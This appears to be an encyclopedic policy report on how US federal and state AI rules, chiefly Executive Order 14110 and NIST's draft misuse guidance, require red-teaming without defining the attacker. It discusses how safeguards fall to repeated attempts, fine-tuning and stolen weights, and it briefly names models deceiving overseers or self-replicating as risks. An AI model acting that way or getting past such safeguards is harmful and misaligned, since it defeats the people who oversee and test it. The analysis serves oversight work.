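# Red-teaming duties without a defined attacker in United States federal and state AI law

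## What is an attacker specification?

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, as an opponent would. An attacker specification describes that opponent: what they want, how skilled they are, how much money and time they have, what they know about the system and what access they start with. AI developers red-team their models to find out, for example, whether a chatbot will help a stranger make a weapon. Since 2023 several American legal instruments have required developers to report the results of such tests, or to publish plans for assessing dangerous models. None of the three best known specifies an attacker: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

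The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a Prussian tabletop exercise of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, with the Soviet Union as red, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams to probe classified computer systems. Computer security still uses the term this way. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a group with permission to emulate a potential opponent's attack. AI developers adopted the term but use it more loosely. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people "red-teamed" eight language models, mostly by typing clever prompts. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research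 centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to imitating an intruder. Executive Order 14110 used its own wider definition, which included structured testing for flaws in general.

### Capabilities and safeguards

The term "red-teaming" covers two different tests. A capability assessment measures what a model can do, such as plan a laboratory procedure or find a software vulnerability. Testers often run it on a version with no safeguards, so that refusals do not hide the model's abilities. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model the public will use, with its refusal training, filters and account checks in place.

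Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes capability assessments, which show whether a developer needs safeguards, from red-teaming, which shows whether the safeguards suffice. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. It suggests running the same exercise on a copy of the model without safeguards so that testers can see what the safeguards contribute.

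Both tests depend on who the attacker is. A capability assessment has to assume what the attacker already knows, because a model adds little to a person who could have done the job alone. A safeguard test has to assume how long the attacker will keep trying. If the attacker holds a copy of the model, capability is almost the only thing left to test. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such an attacker can disable outside monitoring and filtering and can train away the model's own refusals.

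### The parts of a specification

The US missile defence programme provides a good example. In 1992 a Pentagon advisory panel worried that officials were overlooking crude ways of defeating missile defences, and the programme set up a red team to look for them. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) describes how it worked. Each mission had about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees. They got no classified information about the system they were to defeat, and they worked with commercial software, standard machine tools and shop-bought electronics. Several of the devices they built went on to flight tests. The organisers had fixed the attacker's skill, knowledge and equipment in advance, and had deliberately set all three low. The Navy's long-running red team for missile submarines, by contrast, had access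 to the details of its target. The Defense Science Board treats the level of access as a "control variable", which the organiser of a test can adjust.

An attacker specification for an AI model should first state the attacker's aim, which also determines what counts as success. Getting the model to produce one forbidden sentence is a much lower bar than getting a full set of working instructions. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), experts write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

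Zhang separates skill with AI systems from knowledge of the harmful field, since an attacker may have one without the other. A microbiologist, for example, may be poor at writing prompts. Zhang also considers the size and structure of the attacker's organisation and the equipment the attacker already has.

Money and time are the easiest parts to quantify. Zhang grades attackers by budget, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and by time, from less than a day to more than six months. Past cases give a rough guide to which grades are realistic. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, whereas Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. In an American data set of terrorist cases, only about one in twenty involved less than a day of planning,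 so an afternoon of prompting poorly represents the rest.

Knowledge of the system covers what the attacker has learned about the defences, such as which filters run, what they look for, and how many suspicious requests lead to a ban. An outsider has to discover this by trial and error, while some former employees will remember it.

The attacker's access probably changes the test more than anything else. Someone using a public chat window has to get past all of the developer's safeguards. With a developer interface, which lets other programs send requests to the model, the same person can automate thousands of attempts. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, meaning further training on the customer's own examples, which can weaken the model's refusals. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model with nobody watching, so it makes no difference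 to the test whether the weights were published or stolen. Insiders are hard to classify. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts a disgruntled employee in the same grade as a ten-person crime syndicate. The employee has far less money and skill but is already inside, and defending against either takes a comparable investment.

The easiest part of an attacker specification to forget is the rule for when the tester stops. Testing might end after a number of attempts, after a number of hours, or at the first success. Clymer and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by drawing a curve for each tester that plots harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards. A tester whose account would have been banned keeps working, but the developer adds the time a real attacker would have lost. Readers can then use the curve to see how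 many requests were fulfilled after two hours or after two hundred.

### Two attackers

The table compares two illustrative specifications, though most of the numbers have a source. The novice follows Clymer and colleagues, who define a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count only attempts that last more than two weeks. The team's size, budget and time come from the crime syndicate in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who grade attackers from one person with $1,000 and several days up to 1,000 people with $1 billion and years. Those grades describe people who steal AI secrets, but the table applies them to misuse.

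| Part | Novice with a public account | Funded team holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Usable instructions for one attack | The same |
| Skill | Little or no relevant experience | Ten experienced specialists, some able to retrain a model |
| Money and time | Under $30,000; three weeks | Up to $1 million; several months |
| Knowledge of the system | Whatever is public | Whatever the team can learn by studying the model itself |
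| Access | Chat window with filters, logs and bans | Private copy with none of these |
| The tester stops | After three weeks | When more training yields no more useful help |

A model could pass the test on the left and fail the one on the right, and both results would be correct.

Developers also cannot imitate every attacker equally well. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to have at least the means of the attackers it imitates, which is feasible when those attackers are novices. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also describes imitating amateurs as feasible but expresses doubt that testers can match a state. This is difficult partly because states' abilities are classified, so testers do not know what they have to match.

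### Why the number of attempts matters

Take an illustrative case. Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Let *p* be 0.2%. The chance of at least one success is then about 2% after 10 attempts, 18% after 100, 50% after 350 and 86% after 1,000.

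A tester who stops after 100 attempts on this model will find nothing about four times out of five, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will probably get through the same safeguard. Zhang raises this problem for developers' own tests, asking whether a model should count as having failed if it gives way once in five tries or once in a hundred. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, five tries would expose the weakness about 1% of the time and a hundred tries about 18%. The right rule depends on how much time and money the attacker has, so choosing one requires an attacker specification.

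Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be too low or too high. Attackers learn from failure, which raises *p*. Some find a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks nearly any request, and after that *p* is close to 1. But account bans limit *n*, and a prompt that failed for a good reason may keep failing however often someone repeats it. The formula is only a guide to how fast small chances add up. They also add up across users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still give out dangerous information when it answers billions of requests. They offer a method for forecasting such failures at up to about a thousand times the number of queries tested.

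A company can truthfully say "we red-teamed it" whether an employee typed ten prompts, an automated system ran thousands, or specialists with access to the model's weights spent months testing it. A clean result means something different in each case, but it never proves the model is safe. According to CSET, red-teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. RAND noted the same difficulty when it proposed security levels for AI companies in 2024. If a framework lets each organisation define its own requirements, with no shared understanding of the attacker, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes.

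### Naming a harm is not naming an attacker

The requirement "The model must not help anyone build a biological weapon" specifies a harm but not an attacker, so a tester can't tell from it whom to recruit or how long to let them work. A tester could determine both if the requirement were "The model must not give useful help to a lone graduate student who has six months."

Zhang considers a very similar case, in which a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology acts alone over several months, with a shared university laboratory and almost no money. This person already has most of the textbook knowledge, so a virology quiz would measure the wrong thing. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning and logistics, and using people with doctorates as the testers. If the attacker were a beginner attempting the same harm, the quiz would be more relevant and undergraduates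 might be suitable testers.

A requirement can look complete without specifying an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers an example requirement, that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model, and then adds that it is valuable to state which attackers the developer has considered and what it has assumed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red-teaming with the older practice of red-teaming in computer security, finds that AI red teams often skip this step or speculate about attackers without evidence. It tells them to define the threat as specifically as they can and keep to that definition. The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk chiefly by the size and kind of the harm, which leaves the attacker unspecified.

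### Four legal duties

A law can attach to all this in four ways, and public discussion easily runs them together.

If a law requires testing but does not specify an attacker, a developer may be able to comply by having an employee type ten prompts. CSET warned regulators in 2023 that a testing requirement without a common definition of red-teaming would be "wide open for interpretation".

A duty to report covers tests that the developer has already done. Executive Order 14110 worked mainly in this way. Such a duty alone does not require any testing, and a developer that has run no tests can comply by reporting that fact. It can still be useful, because a government that receives the results can ask who the testers were and when they stopped.

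A developer with a duty to publish a plan must tell the public how it will assess and reduce risk. Twelve companies had already published such plans after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new legislation increasingly builds on them. The developer chooses the content under any headings the law requires. If the law does not require a heading on the attacker, a plan can leave the attacker out and still comply.

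California and New York both require developers to publish a plan and comply with it, which turns the developer's promises into obligations. How much the duty to comply demands depends on how the developer wrote the plan. One company might promise "rigorous testing by experts", while another promises that five specialists with fine-tuning access and $50,000 will spend six weeks testing before each release. A regulator could show that the second company broke its promise by checking how long the testing lasted, but could prove very little against the first. Company lawyers are likely to notice this before the plan is published and to prefer the vaguer promise.

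## What did Executive Order 14110 require?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so AI companies would have duties under it only once an agency acted. Its main instruction on red-teaming gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on those models, including test results. The order also defined "AI red-teaming" in a way that a developer could satisfy without imagining any attacker.

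### The definition

In the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out in a controlled environment and with the developers' help. It adds that dedicated red teams "most often" do this work, using "adversarial methods". Because "often" and "most often" only describe what usually happens, they add no conditions. The definition requires only that the testing have some structure and aim to find flaws.

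The order's examples of flaws are just as broad, and include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour, "limitations", and risks from misuse. Only misuse has to involve somebody with bad intentions. A hiring tool can rank women below men for an honest recruiter, and a chatbot can invent a court case when a lawyer asks for a real one. A company that asked its model ten thousand ordinary questions and counted the wrong answers could fairly claim to have done AI red-teaming as the order defined it.

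Computer security defines red-teaming more narrowly. In NIST's glossary, a red team emulates a potential opponent's attack, and a *red team exercise* should reflect real-world conditions and simulate an attempt to compromise an organisation's mission or business. A test with no attacker meets neither definition. But neither specifies which attacker to imitate, so if the White House had copied them, it would have required tests to include an attacker but left developers to choose which one.

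Before NIST issued its guidance, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objected that the order had turned red-teaming into an umbrella term that arguably included automated scanning and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). Security specialists distinguish these practices because their methods differ, and the Center warned against conflating them as agencies carried out the order. It also saw a legal problem. American law gives some protection to researchers who break into software in good faith, for example through an exemption in copyright law, but it was unclear whether that protection covered someone who coaxed a chatbot into giving discriminatory answers. The order called both activities red-teaming without clarifying whether the same protection applied.

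The Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry security experts, told NIST that testing should be only one part of a security programme, alongside measures such as risk assessment and incident response plans. It also stressed the difference between security testing and other testing, Mitchell (2024) reported in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*.

Other groups accepted the broader meaning and tried to clarify it. ITI (2024), a trade association of technology companies, told NIST that red-teaming in security reflects an actual attack, whereas for AI models it covers a broader set of flaws. Most of ITI's own examples were still attacks, such as malicious prompts, poisoned training data and the extraction of private data from a model. ITI also said that a traditional red team stops once it has extracted the data, but a team testing an AI system may need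 to keep going to find out how else it could change the model's behaviour.

CSET (2024) urged NIST not to limit the term "red-teaming" to typing prompts. It wanted the whole system around a model tested, and it wanted developers of foundation models to use three sets of testers: their own staff, outside experts working to the developer's design, and a fully independent organisation. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, it suggested including subject experts, who could tell when expert knowledge determines whether a use is dangerous or harmless. That is close to asking how skilled the attacker is, although CSET framed it as a question about who should do the testing.

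The broad definition is defensible because the order dealt with civil rights, privacy and consumer protection as well as security, and many of the harms it listed need no attacker. Requiring an attacker would have excluded most tests for bias. But the definition is a problem in section 4.2, which used the same term for tests concerning weapons and hacking, because the choice of attacker can determine the results of those tests.

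### Which models, and on what authority

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Section 3(k) defines such a model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that is useful in many contexts and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks:

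- making it substantially easier for "non-experts" to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model meets the definition even if the developer ships it with safeguards. It also meets the definition if someone could "easily" modify it to do these things. The definition therefore depends on what the model can do without its safeguards.

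The order used computing power as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which cannot be measured before the model exists. Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Such a cluster could reach the general threshold in 11 days and the biological one in 1,000 seconds, according to a footnote in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). In a Federal Register notice in September 2024, Commerce estimated that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the general threshold.

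The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President make sure that American industry can supply the national defence. The Act also lets the President obtain information and require reports from companies, including for studies of what an industry can do. This probably explains much of the form of the duty, because the Act's wording plainly covers requiring reports, while a power to tell a company how to test its product would be much harder to find there.

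Even the power to demand reports was open to dispute. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, expected attention to turn to whether a president could compel private companies to disclose such information by executive order. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for securing supplies in wartime. She cited other uses of the Act, such as for semiconductors, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), an account from an advocacy group that opposed the policy. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, points out that the order was driven by worries about broad "societal harms", which fit poorly in a statute about defence production. The Center for AI Policy,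 in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly.

### A duty to report

Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training, who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected. Clause (C) of section 4.2(a)(i) also required them to report the model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST" and any measures they had taken to meet safety objectives.

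The guidance did not exist yet. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct AI red-teaming tests. Commerce's own deadline fell at the end of January, six months earlier. NIST (2023) was still collecting the public's suggestions until 2 February. The order therefore included an interim rule. Until the guidance was ready, a company's report had to include the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

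- lowering the barrier to entry for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, meaning working attacks that use them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could replicate itself or spread.

The words "any" and "has conducted" limited the duty to tests that had already happened. A company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report, and section 4.2 did not require it to run the tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, likewise thought in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that results on the four subjects were worth reporting where the developer had run the relevant evaluations.

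A government lawyer could have argued the opposite from the permanent part of the clause. A duty to report results "based on guidance developed by NIST" seems to presuppose that companies will test according to that guidance, so a company with no results would be withholding something it was expected to provide. The argument has some merit, but it infers an expensive obligation from an assumption. The order's text required companies to "provide" information, reports or records.

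A duty to report without a duty to test lets a developer avoid telling the government about a dangerous ability by not looking for it. This risk was probably small for the leading companies in 2023 and 2024, since they were testing anyway. METR, for example, had already examined GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in partnership with their developers. A newcomer less interested in safety could more easily have skipped testing.

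METR noticed another oddity in clause (C), which gives "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests" as an example of a safety measure. If a test scores how much a model helps with a biological weapon, improved performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety". This drafting mistake is easy to make when one term covers both capability assessments and safeguard tests.

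### The attackers in the text

Executive Order 14110 does contain pieces of an attacker, scattered over clauses with different purposes.

The interim subject on biological weapons refers to "non-state actors", which excludes governments but includes everyone else, from a student working alone to a sect like Aum Shinrikyo with tens of millions of dollars. "Barrier to entry" suggests people who could not manage without help, but the barrier might be knowledge, equipment or materials, and testing one would reveal little about the others. The clause also doesn't specify how much time or access the attacker has. One company could test its model through the public chat window and another could test a copy without safeguards, and both would report under the same heading.

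The term "non-experts" comes from section 3(k), where it helps determine which models count as dual-use. It does not directly govern how anyone tests those models. A developer that used the term in its tests would have to decide which field the person lacks expertise in, since a good chemist and a sixteen-year-old are both non-experts in virology. The term also covers different people from "non-state actors" in the reporting clause. A trained microbiologist working for a terrorist group is both a non-state actor and an expert, so a developer that recruited only novices as testers would cover the people in the definition but miss some of those in the reporting clause.

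The order uses the phrase "sophisticated threats" in its requirements for reports on training. Companies had to describe the physical and computer security that protected the integrity of the training process against such threats, so this attacker is someone trying to tamper with the model while the company builds it. The phrase suggests skill and resources, perhaps those of a criminal gang or an intelligence service, but the order never defines it, and companies did not have to test their protections against anyone. The next clause, on protecting the model's weights, mentions no threat. That is odd, because an attacker who stole the weights would have a copy of the model without outside safeguards.

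The other three interim subjects don't specify an attacker. A teenager and a foreign intelligence service may both look for software vulnerabilities, but the same model would help one much more than the other. "Influence real or virtual events" could cover both a propaganda campaign and a program that books flights. With self-replication, there may be no human attacker, since the concern is that the model copies itself. The same is true of section 3(k)'s example of a model that escapes human control through deception. A tester would then have to treat the model as the attacker, which requires quite different tests from those for human misuse.

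Two other passages in the order were more specific about attackers, but neither was connected to the duty to report test results. Section 4.2(c) concerned "foreign malicious cyber actors" who rent American cloud computing, and required Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers training large models. Section 4.6 described people who fine-tune a model with published weights or remove its safeguards, which is a fairly exact description of an attacker's access, but it only began a public consultation.

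### The survey of January 2024

Commerce used its power within the 90 days. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Raimondo announced at a Stanford event that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to obtain information from AI companies. On 26 January the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which regularly surveys defence industries, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. Three days later the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had used the Act to compel reports of "vital information, especially AI safety test results".

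On the order's first anniversary, the Department of Commerce stated in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* that companies had notified it of their red-team safety test results, training plans and large computing clusters. The public could not see these reports because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Officials may have learned which attackers the testers imitated, but outsiders had no way to find out.

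### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information on an ongoing basis, but the survey collected it only once. On 11 September 2024, four months before President Trump revoked the order, the Bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register that would have required regular reports. It would have covered American citizens, permanent residents, organisations and anyone located in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquired a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A separate survey would have covered models trained mainly on biological data. The Bureau expected between zero and fifteen companies to qualify.

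Each company would send an email every quarter listing its activities and plans. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The rule copied the order's broad definition of red-teaming almost word for word, including discriminatory outputs and the words "most often". The questions had to cover the results of "relevant AI red-team testing", but the binding text omitted the reference to NIST's guidance and all four interim subjects, which appeared only in the explanatory introduction. METR asked the Bureau to restore both. Without them, "relevant" had nothing to refer to, and the binding text no longer included "non-state actors", the only phrase in the reporting duty that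 limited who a misuser might be.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes red-teaming more narrowly than the definition does, as testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or making it easier for non-experts to develop weapons. This is a capability assessment that gives a rough idea of the attacker's skill. A company relying on the press release would have prepared different documents from one relying on the definition.

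The rule covered red-team results in a single line, but its introduction gave several reasons for collecting test results, and these call for different tests. Defence manufacturers needed to know whether a model was reliable enough to build into their products, which can be tested without an attacker. They also needed to know whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on. The government also wanted to prepare for "foreign adversaries or non-state actors" using models to develop weapons, which again included states among the possible misusers.

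The rule's one strength was that the Bureau could ask about more than the listed topics. An official could have asked each developer whom its testers had imitated, how long they had worked and whether they had faced the model's safeguards. This would have been manageable with at most fifteen companies to question, but it depended on an official thinking to ask.

### What commenters wanted defined

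Commenters had until 11 October 2024, and many complained about definitions, though mostly of other terms. Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, and what obligations a volunteer has to the government after contributing to an open-source model that later crosses the threshold. Encode asked for a clearer definition of models trained primarily on biological data. ITIF proposed replacing computing power with measured performance as the trigger for reporting. In its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), MIRI, a research nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, conceded that computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, since the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, but considered it the best available. MIRI also listed dangerous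 abilities whose test results the Bureau should request, including persuasion and military research.

The Bureau had estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each if there are fifteen. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied that its members thought this estimate too low, asked that reports be required only annually, and complained that the rule lacked the detail companies would need to comply.

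METR and the Future of Life Institute came closest to defining the attacker. METR proposed that the Bureau request the results of human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Companies would report the participants' experience, how long they had, what software surrounded the model and whether the model had been trained not to refuse harmful requests. Those details cover the attacker's skill and time and part of the attacker's access. With them, the government could at least have seen if, for example, one company tested with novices for an afternoon and another with biologists for a month.

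The Future of Life Institute asked for anonymised profiles of the testers, with their field, years of experience and any financial ties to the developer. It also wanted the raw data, because averages can hide the most important results. In its example, a model improves a hundred biologists' ability to obtain a biological weapon by 10% on average, but ten of them improve by 20%, so an attacker like those ten would gain twice as much as the average suggests.

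None of these commenters asked the Bureau to specify what kind of attacker a test should imitate. Profiles of the testers would have helped a careful reader guess, but testers can be very different from the attackers they imitate. For example, if an expert had imitated a beginner, the report would have described the tester as an expert.

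## Did federal guidance say who the attacker is?

NIST came closest to defining the attacker in its draft guidelines, AI 800-1. It told developers to identify likely attackers and compare their red teams with those attackers, but it left the choice of attacker to the developer. NIST described the guidelines as voluntary from the start and appears never to have finished them.

In February 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS 2024) urged NIST to distinguish between types of red-teaming and to give guidance on threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. It also asked for guidance on "adversary simulation", in which testers realistically imitate persistent, highly motivated and well-resourced attackers.

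NIST published the first draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 26 July 2024, the order's deadline. Its glossary copied the order's broad definition of red-teaming, so it did not distinguish between types of red-teaming. But the guidelines covered only deliberate misuse and left bias and false answers to other documents, so in practice the red-teaming they recommended always had an attacker, even though the definition did not require one.

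### What developers should write down

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes attackers in "threat profiles". Each profile has four parts: the malicious task, the attacker or attackers who might attempt it, how they could use the model, and how this could cause harm. Under the draft, developers should list their profiles before training a model, using real data, case studies or expert opinion. A footnote notes that one capability may need several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state might make different uses of a model that finds software vulnerabilities. The developer then estimates how likely and how serious each kind of misuse is, considering the attackers' motives, capacity and number, and the tools they already have.

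The definition of a threat profile doesn't include the attacker's skill, money or time, so "a terrorist group" would be enough to fill in its second part.

In Practice 4.2, which covers red-teaming of safeguards, NIST recommends comparing the red team's "expertise, resources, and time available" with those of "a relevant threat actor". If the team falls short, the developer should consider making its job easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or dividing the task into smaller pieces. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could. The developer should also consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited interface to the weights, and find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds.

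These recommendations touch on every part of an attacker specification except the stopping rule. The draft recommends that developers decide how to measure the team's success, but it doesn't address when a team that keeps failing may stop. It also gives no values for the other parts, such as a budget or a number of weeks.

NIST acknowledged that developers may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that some realistic imitations of an attack would be dangerous or unethical, such as trying to make a volatile substance.

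### What changed between the drafts

NIST drew on feedback from more than 70 experts for the second draft, according to Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. These are the changes that affect the attacker:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat profile | Capability, attacker and malicious task; no glossary entry | Glossary entry with four parts |
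| Attacker's access in capability assessments | The model's weights, plus other tools | Not stated; the developer gets the best performance it can, by fine-tuning or other means |
| Safeguard test | To justify calling misuse unlikely, verify that an adequately resourced red team fails | Evaluate whether an adequately resourced red team succeeds |
| Testers | Outside experts, meaningfully independent of the developer | Independence is one factor to consider |
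| How long a result holds | The developer defines a period | The developer considers what may become public about evading the safeguards |
| Kinds of attacker | None listed | Examples for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks |

The July draft partly specified the attacker by assuming that the attacker holds the weights. Dropping this assumption may have made little practical difference, because a developer that fine-tunes its own model to get the best results does much of what such an attacker would do.

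The change to the safeguard test seems more important. Under the July wording, a developer could call misuse unlikely only if a capable red team had tried and failed to get past the safeguards. The January draft still recommends evidence that safeguards work before anyone relies on them, but it gives red-teaming as only one example.

NIST also changed how it wanted developers to handle any gap between the red team and the attacker. In July, it wanted them to account for the gap explicitly when they interpreted the result. In January, it put more weight on closing the gap by giving the red team extra resources or an easier task. That is better if it works, but in Practice 4.2 NIST no longer asks developers to state the gap that remains.

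### The attackers in the appendices

The January draft's new appendices contain the most specific descriptions of attackers in the guidelines. The one on chemical and biological misuse separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from everyone else. It then offers three illustrative profiles of non-state attackers:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and perhaps access to relevant facilities;
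- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant field;
- a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources.

Developers can assess each attacker's laboratory experience, available time, ability to obtain materials and skill with AI models, including whether that attacker could fine-tune a model or steal its weights. The second profile resembles Zhang's radicalised microbiologist but doesn't specify a shared laboratory or a timetable of several months.

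The same appendix gives fairly specific advice on uplift studies. Participants' expertise should match the attacker's, and if the study simulates malicious use, the time they get should match too. Researchers who compress a several-week project into a few hours should shrink the task to fit. Laboratory studies should allow several attempts, because people typically improve after failing at first. NIST also shares the Future of Life Institute's concern about averages and suggests looking closely at the best performers.

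For cyberattacks, the appendix starts with security specialists' existing distinction between hackers linked to states and criminals who want money. It then divides both groups by sophistication, separating those that use previously unknown software flaws or build their own tools from those that rely on tools anyone can get. The appendix also covers how many attempts an attacker can make. Someone probing a poorly defended web application may get many tries, while someone attacking a closely monitored system may need to succeed the first time. A model that fails nine times out of ten could therefore help the first attacker but be nearly useless to the second.

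NIST includes a calculation of how automation might increase harm. Suppose a model takes over a task that uses 20% of an attacker's working time. The attacker can then carry out 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attacks, an increase of 25%. This result depends on who the attacker is. For a group that spent only 2% of its time on the task, the increase is about 2%. NIST warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple, since each new target may be harder to compromise than the last, and cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

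The appendices use weaker language than the main text. They mostly describe what organisations "can" or "may" do, whereas the main text more often uses "should" or a plain instruction. The chemical and biological appendix also treats detailed profiles as necessary mainly for models that may increase what malicious actors can do, and developers of other models can use simpler methods.

Under the guidance, companies would also get help from government agencies, which hold sensitive information about attackers that companies lack. Agencies could supply "appropriate threat profiles" for companies to test against. For publication, the guidance suggests broad categories of attacker and advises caution with detailed profiles. This caution is sensible because a detailed scenario could help a real attacker, but it means a developer could follow the guidance closely and still keep its attacker specification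 from the public.

### One passage, two developers

The documentation list for Practice 4.2 shows that developers still have considerable freedom in designing red-team exercises. For each exercise, the developer should describe the risks it addresses and the team's goal, composition, expertise, resources, access and time. The developer should also briefly summarize the results.

Two imaginary companies both worry about biological weapons. The first chooses a lone attacker with little expertise as its threat profile, so it recruits five biology students and gives them two weeks with the public chat window. The second chooses an organised, funded group, so it hires virologists and machine-learning engineers and gives them three months with a copy of the model that they can fine-tune.

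Each company fills in every item on the list. Each also records its threat profiles and explains why it considers their coverage adequate, as Practice 1.2 recommends. Both have followed the guidelines, although the first company's test was much easier for a model to pass.

The paperwork would still be useful, as would the similar details METR wanted the Commerce Department to collect. Anyone who read the paperwork could see that the first company had learned almost nothing about well-funded groups.

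But the list covers the red team's time and resources, not the attacker's. NIST recommends comparing the two but doesn't list the comparison as something to document. A reader would learn that the students had two weeks, but might not learn whether the company expects its lone attacker to give up after two weeks or a year. The company also decides which attacker is "relevant" and what makes a red team "adequately resourced", since the glossary defines neither term. And because the guidelines are voluntary, the company could skip the exercise.

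### A draft when the order ended

NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order. The comment period ran until 15 March (NIST, 2025). AI 800-1 was still a draft in March 2026, according to an update to Werner's article that month. The order's reporting duty had relied on NIST's guidance, but the guidance on misuse was unfinished when the order ended.

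The second draft also cited the presidential national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024. As NIST notes, the memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute, then NIST's centre for testing advanced models, to issue guidance on how developers should "test, evaluate, and manage risks" from dual-use foundation models.

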